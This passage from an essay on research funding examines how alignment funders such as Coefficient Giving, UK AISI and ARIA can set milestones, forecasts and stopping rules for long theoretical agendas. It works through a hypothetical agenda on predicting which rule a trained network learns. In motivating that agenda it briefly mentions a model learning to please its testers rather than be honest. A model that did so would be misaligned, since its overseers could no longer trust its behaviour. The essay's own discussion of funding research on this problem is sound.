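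In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded their Superalignment team, which had existed for ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% share of computing power it had been promised. By late 2025, OpenAI had several safety teams but no named successor to Superalignment.

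None of this shows that the research had failed. The team had used less than a quarter of its time, its first results were mildly encouraging, and other groups still study how weak models can supervise strong ones. The team's disbanding is better evidence about whether a company will keep a four-year promise when its priorities change than about whether the agenda failed.

### The three records side by side

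The table shows how the agendas rate on the signs that earlier sections applied to neural networks. "Missing" means that outsiders lack the evidence to give a grade. The MIRI column is the least certain because MIRI kept its largest effort in these years private.

| Sign | MIRI's mathematics | ARC's explanations | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts come true | Bad: less progress by 2020 than its leaders expected | Bad for 2022; the next falls due in 2027 | Missing: few dated forecasts |
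| Success on tests set by others | One very favourable review of logical induction; missing for the 2017 work | Missing: ARC sets its own tests | Bad on classification; unclear on finding unknown concepts |
| Use by outsiders | Some, for the older ideas; missing for the 2017 work | Little so far, apart from a public contest | Good: many groups use the released tools |
| Changes forced by evidence | Good, but missing whether it came in time | Good: a clearer target and a bolder claim | Good at DeepMind, after a late test |
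| Comparison with a baseline | Missing | Very good on wide random networks; bad on all but the tiniest trained ones | Bad against linear probes |
| Openness | Good until 2018, then bad | Limited at first, good since 2025 | Good |

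## How can funders and researchers set conditions for continuing?

Some of the grades in that table are missing because nobody agreed at the start what the team would forecast, publish or compare itself with. A funder can ask for these commitments before it pays. Alignment funders already set some conditions, but mostly for projects much shorter than a research agenda.

### What funders ask for now

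The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security work in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. To commit that much money, it has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

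New grantees usually start with a short grant. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving preferred to start with one or two years of funding and consider renewal once it had more evidence of success. For technical work, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered six months to two years of funding for a single project. Established groups can get longer grants. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had four years of support before the funder's staff recommended a three-year renewal worth $68 million.

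Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new non-profit whose founders came from AISI and the research group Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Both conditions measure inputs, so they can show that Resolution is able to use the money, but not that its research is progressing. That may be reasonable for an organisation with no results yet, though it postpones the harder task of setting conditions on research progress.

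AISI leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and charities that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Under the rules in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects normally last 6 to 24 months, and the funders pay monthly in arrears after receiving reports on milestones. If a team can't finish, the funders may end the funding or ask for some of it back after a formal review, unless the team has valid reasons. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave summer 2026 as the expected time for reopening applications, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so a team could meet every milestone and have no second round to apply to.

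Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) comes closest to having a written stopping rule. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme develops ways to prove mathematically that AI systems and the things they build are safe. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for teams to build the programme's software, offers grants of 27 or 30 months, with quarterly milestones and a go/no-go decision after 12 months. ARIA uses that decision to redirect a project or, if it sees no viable way forward, to close it.

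Smaller funds offer less time. AISF, the AI Safety Fund, limited projects in its cybersecurity call to one year and $600,000.

A theorist with a five-year plan would therefore need at least two or three of these grants in a row. Each renewal application would be an early review, timed by the length of the grant rather than by when the research could produce results. The comparison of biologists on long and short grants suggests that early reviews discourage people from starting difficult work.

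### A cancellation nobody had scheduled

ARIA has also been unusually frank about a change of direction. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the programme's machine learning, and had offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but it never chose a winner. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted to pay for now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

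Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's rewritten plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

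Dalrymple expected no winner and had a chief executive willing to back him, yet he admitted that abandoning the selection so late hadn't occurred to him until somebody asked. This is only one anecdote, but it is a good argument for deciding in advance when to ask whether to stop. ARIA also stopped because other people's progress had made the work less valuable, not because a team had failed. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the result would soon arrive without the grant.

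### Seven things to write down

An invented research agenda can illustrate what a funder and a team could agree on. Suppose that in every maze used to train a network, the exit is a green door on the right. The network might learn to look for green doors, or it might learn to keep going right. Its behaviour in training would be the same either way, but would differ in a maze with the green door on the left. A developer would have the same problem if a model had learned to please its testers instead of being honest. Five theorists ask for $2 million a year for five years to find a way to predict which rule a network will learn before anyone trains it.

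1. The team states its hard core: a quantity that people can calculate before training determines which rule the network learns. The team may change its formula for the quantity, but if it decides that no such quantity exists, it must apply again with a new agenda.
2. It records dated forecasts with probabilities. One might be a 60% chance that by the end of year two its formula will be right on at least 30 of 40 new tasks for small networks.
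3. It names a baseline and a result that would count against the approach. The baseline is to train a cheap, much smaller network on the same data and see which rule it learns. If the formula isn't at least ten percentage points more accurate than this trial on language models by year four, that counts against the agenda.
4. It logs every change to the theory, the result that prompted it and any new prediction that follows.
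5. Outsiders write the test tasks and keep them secret until the team has fixed its formula.
6. The funder and the team set reviews for the end of years two and four, and agree what the funder will do after each possible result.
7. The funder reserves the fifth year's money. If it renews the grant, the team keeps working. If not, the team spends the year publishing its code, tests, log and failed attempts, and its members look for other jobs.

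The third step has the best evidence. Comparisons with simple rivals changed minds about both neural networks and sparse autoencoders, and ARC found a better method by trying to beat random sampling. There is some evidence for the review dates from the drug companies that depended on one product and from ARPA-E, whose staff act on bad news, but neither case involved a theory that might need five years.

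The first and fourth steps rest mostly on judgement, drawing on Lakatos's reading of history and on the trouble later reviewers had reconstructing the theoretical commitments of Soar and ACT-R. A log would have saved those reviewers a lot of work, but that doesn't show it would have led to better decisions. Keeping one takes little effort, though, since one line per change is enough.

The last step is also a judgement, based partly on how little outsiders could learn from Cyc. ARIA already requires the teams building its tools to release their software under open licences, so others can use the work if a project closes. Lakatos's advice to refuse money penalises researchers for being candid, and paying for the final year should also reduce that penalty. AISI's partial refunds could increase it, although the exception for valid reasons may limit this effect.

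### Keeping score in public

Forecasts with probabilities are useful because anyone can score them. A common method is to subtract the probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If a team makes ten forecasts at 80% and only five come true, its average score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The funder then knows to discount the team's next 80% forecast. One forecast is very little evidence, so a team should make perhaps ten small ones a year.

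John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, shows how much a researcher can do without a funder's rules. He has published an update on his plan around the end of each year for several years. The plan depends on the idea that very different minds will tend to form the same basic concepts. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) first wants to understand agents and concepts well enough to read an AI's own concepts reliably, then look among them for a good goal and redirect the AI's internal search process towards it. He writes that the plan has changed little in recent years, so readers can compare each update with the full version from 2023.

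These updates let readers see changes in the plan. He originally planned for AI to learn human values, and readers of *The Plan* (2022) discussed his change of target in the comments. In 2024 he and his collaborator estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. Few researchers volunteer such an estimate. At least one reader has since complained that his progress doesn't match how close he said he was.

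The updates are a weaker test. Wentworth judges his own progress, and other researchers have been less impressed by the technical results. In *The Plan* (2023) he explains that he works on obstacles many plans share and isn't really trying to make one plan happen. That is a sensible way to choose problems, but it makes failure hard to define, because an obstacle still matters after any particular plan has failed. A prediction about the obstacle, with a deadline and a test run by someone else, would fix much of this.

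### Milestones that are too easy

A team whose funding depends on a milestone will want an easy one, even if the team is honest, because cautious people also prefer targets they expect to hit. But reaching the milestone means little if most infeasible agendas would reach it too, so the funder should ask someone outside the team how likely an infeasible agenda is to do so.

ARIA's go/no-go decision has this weakness. After 12 months, ARIA assesses the teams building the main software on how well they have worked out what the software must do. A team could specify the software thoroughly and later find that nobody can build it. The check can still catch a team that has misunderstood its users, but it provides little evidence about whether the larger idea works.

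Resolution has a different way to avoid empty success. Its stated aim is to make progress towards alignment or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard, which gives its researchers a respectable way to report bad news. But nearly every struggling team can say it has found an obstacle, so the funder should count an obstacle as a result only if outsiders can check it, for example by verifying a proof or reproducing a failure.

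Frequent outside tests make it harder for a programme to hide that its targets are easy. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for secure software, divides the work into eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a system for six weeks, and a separate team attacks it for one week. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a new target with ARIA's staff. ARIA will not let one organisation be both builder and attacker. This should produce trustworthy results quickly, but if the target changes every eight weeks, it will be hard to tell whether the teams are improving. They could repeat one old target every few cycles to measure this. Theoretical work rarely produces something to attack in six weeks, so the maze agenda needs longer intervals.

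### The same agenda, reviewed twice

Before the maze agenda starts, the funder writes down its guesses:

- The approach has a 30% chance of being feasible.
- By year two, 80% of feasible agendas would pass the milestone, and so would 50% of infeasible ones, because a theory can be right about small networks and useless for large ones.
- By year four, 75% of feasible agendas would beat the baseline by the agreed margin, and 10% of infeasible ones would.
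- Renewal would cost $20 million. A feasible agenda would then have a 50% chance of success, and success would be worth $200 million.

Renewal is worth its $20 million cost if the funder thinks the agenda has more than a 20% chance of being feasible, because 0.2 × 0.5 × $200 million is $20 million. If 200 teams proposed agendas like this one, their reviews would turn out roughly as follows.

| Year two | Year four | Agendas | Feasible ones among them | Decision |
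|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 43 | 36 (84%) | Renew |
| Miss | Pass | 16 | 9 (56%) | Renew |
| Pass | Miss | 75 | 12 (16%) | Close |
| Miss | Miss | 66 | 3 (5%) | Close |

In one version of the story, the team's formula is right on only 26 of the 40 tasks at the end of year two, four short of the milestone, and the funder's belief falls from 30% to 15%. That is too low to justify a $20 million renewal, but the funder doesn't have to decide on renewal yet. The team still has about a one in five chance of passing the second milestone in two more years, and if it does, renewal will be worth about $36 million more than it costs. The funder therefore pays for the two years, because that chance is worth about $7 million and they cost $4 million.

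In the log, 11 of the 14 mistakes came from tasks where the two rules were about equally simple. The team changes its formula to handle these ties and records a prediction about language models that follows from the change. In year four, the formula is right on 82 of 100 tasks, compared with 70 for the cheap trial. Belief rises to 56%, and the funder renews the grant.

In the other version, the team looks better at first. It gets 33 of the 40 tasks right in year two, and belief rises to 41%. By year four, its formula is right on 68 of the 100 tasks and the cheap trial on 70. The log lists nine changes since the first review, seven of them made to repair a single wrong answer. The team asks for two more years and plausibly explains that language models turned out to be messier than expected. But belief is now 16%, and the funder had allowed for that kind of trouble when it set the milestone.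 The funder declines to renew, and the team spends its fifth year winding down in an orderly way.

The funder might be wrong about that team, since using the two reviews means closing 15 of the 60 feasible agendas among the 200. But renewing all 200 without reviews would only break even, while using the reviews gains an average of $6.6 million per agenda.

The numbers also help with the objection that early reviews punish exploration. If the funder closed every agenda that missed its first milestone, the average gain would fall to $5.3 million, even after counting the money saved. Patience pays here because the first milestone is weak evidence. If only 20% of infeasible agendas passed it, continuing after a miss would just about break even. A funder should therefore use an early review mainly to find problems, and rely on a later one to decide about renewal. (HHMI's lenient first review and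 stricter second one followed much the same pattern.)

These probabilities are all guesses, and the funder could reach almost any decision by changing them after seeing the results. So it should write them down before the grant starts, preferably after several people have guessed separately. If circumstances change, as they did for ARIA, the funder can depart from the rule, but it should record why.

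### Reviewers who follow the same fashions

Outside reviewers can share a field's prejudices. A panel of AI researchers in 1970 would have closed a neural network project and believed it was right to do so. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for entirely new ways to align superintelligence, even though it thought the current approaches might all be insufficient. Being open about this was sensible, but applicants with unfamiliar ideas were still at a disadvantage.

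According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a researcher helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal, and a panel independent of that researcher then assesses it. This avoids the bias of having a proposal's advocate also judge it, but it can do little about assumptions that the advocate and the panel both learned in the same field.

Reviewers from outside alignment could help, since a statistician can check whether the formula beat the baseline trial without having an opinion about theories of learning. This is another reason to choose a baseline in advance, because comparing two numbers takes less research judgement than deciding whether an agenda is promising. Arb Research's annual review, which includes critiques and work that didn't succeed, also provides some independent scrutiny. But its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they say they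 mostly covered work that people can already write papers about.

A committee isn't always better than one person. Coefficient Giving's simpler approval process leaves fewer people to spot a mistake, but it lets one enthusiastic investigator back an idea that a committee would have rejected. The greater danger may be that so much of the money comes from one funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving will give $1 billion in 2026, while the other funders with an estimate will give about $780 million between them. If the largest funder stops funding an agenda, it needs a real chance of being considered by other funders, by people who took no part in the first decision.

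### Reopening a closed agenda

Some sound ideas fail because the tools they need don't exist yet. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, has had this problem for much of its history. ARIA notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, which is too slow for most software. But in a recent test on 12,504 specifications, AI models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. Those tasks were much smaller than seL4, but ARIA thinks AI can now make the method practical on a larger scale.

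A team closing its agenda should therefore write down what would make it worth reopening. For the maze theorists, it might be a way to measure some property of large networks that they could only estimate. Somebody still has to check whether that has happened, and AI can make the check much cheaper. If there is a 2% chance each year that new tools have made the closed agenda worth $30 million, checking is worth up to $600,000 a year. That is too little to justify the check if three people would need a year and $1 million to rebuild the tests, but enough to justify it every year if an AI system can rerun them from the team's archive for $50,000.

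In the stopping model, a stopped programme can never restart. If restarting is cheap and the archive is good enough, closing an agenda by mistake does less harm, so a funder can reasonably close a doubtful one sooner. But AI labour makes continuing cheaper too, so a small team might keep an agenda going for a fraction of what it used to cost.

It is unclear how far this applies to theory. Resolution is betting heavily on automated research, encouraged by how quickly AI systems have improved at mathematics, including the disproof of a well-known Paul Erdős conjecture. Its founders still think the best human researchers are better at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They expect some of AI's mistakes to be very hard to catch, and aren't confident that automation will work in time.

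That judgement is also the easiest thing for a closed theoretical agenda to lose when its people leave. An AI system can repeat a calculation from the archive, but the archive may not record that the team spent eight months on an attractive definition before learning why it was useless. The theorists should write that down during their final year, even though journals are unlikely to publish it.
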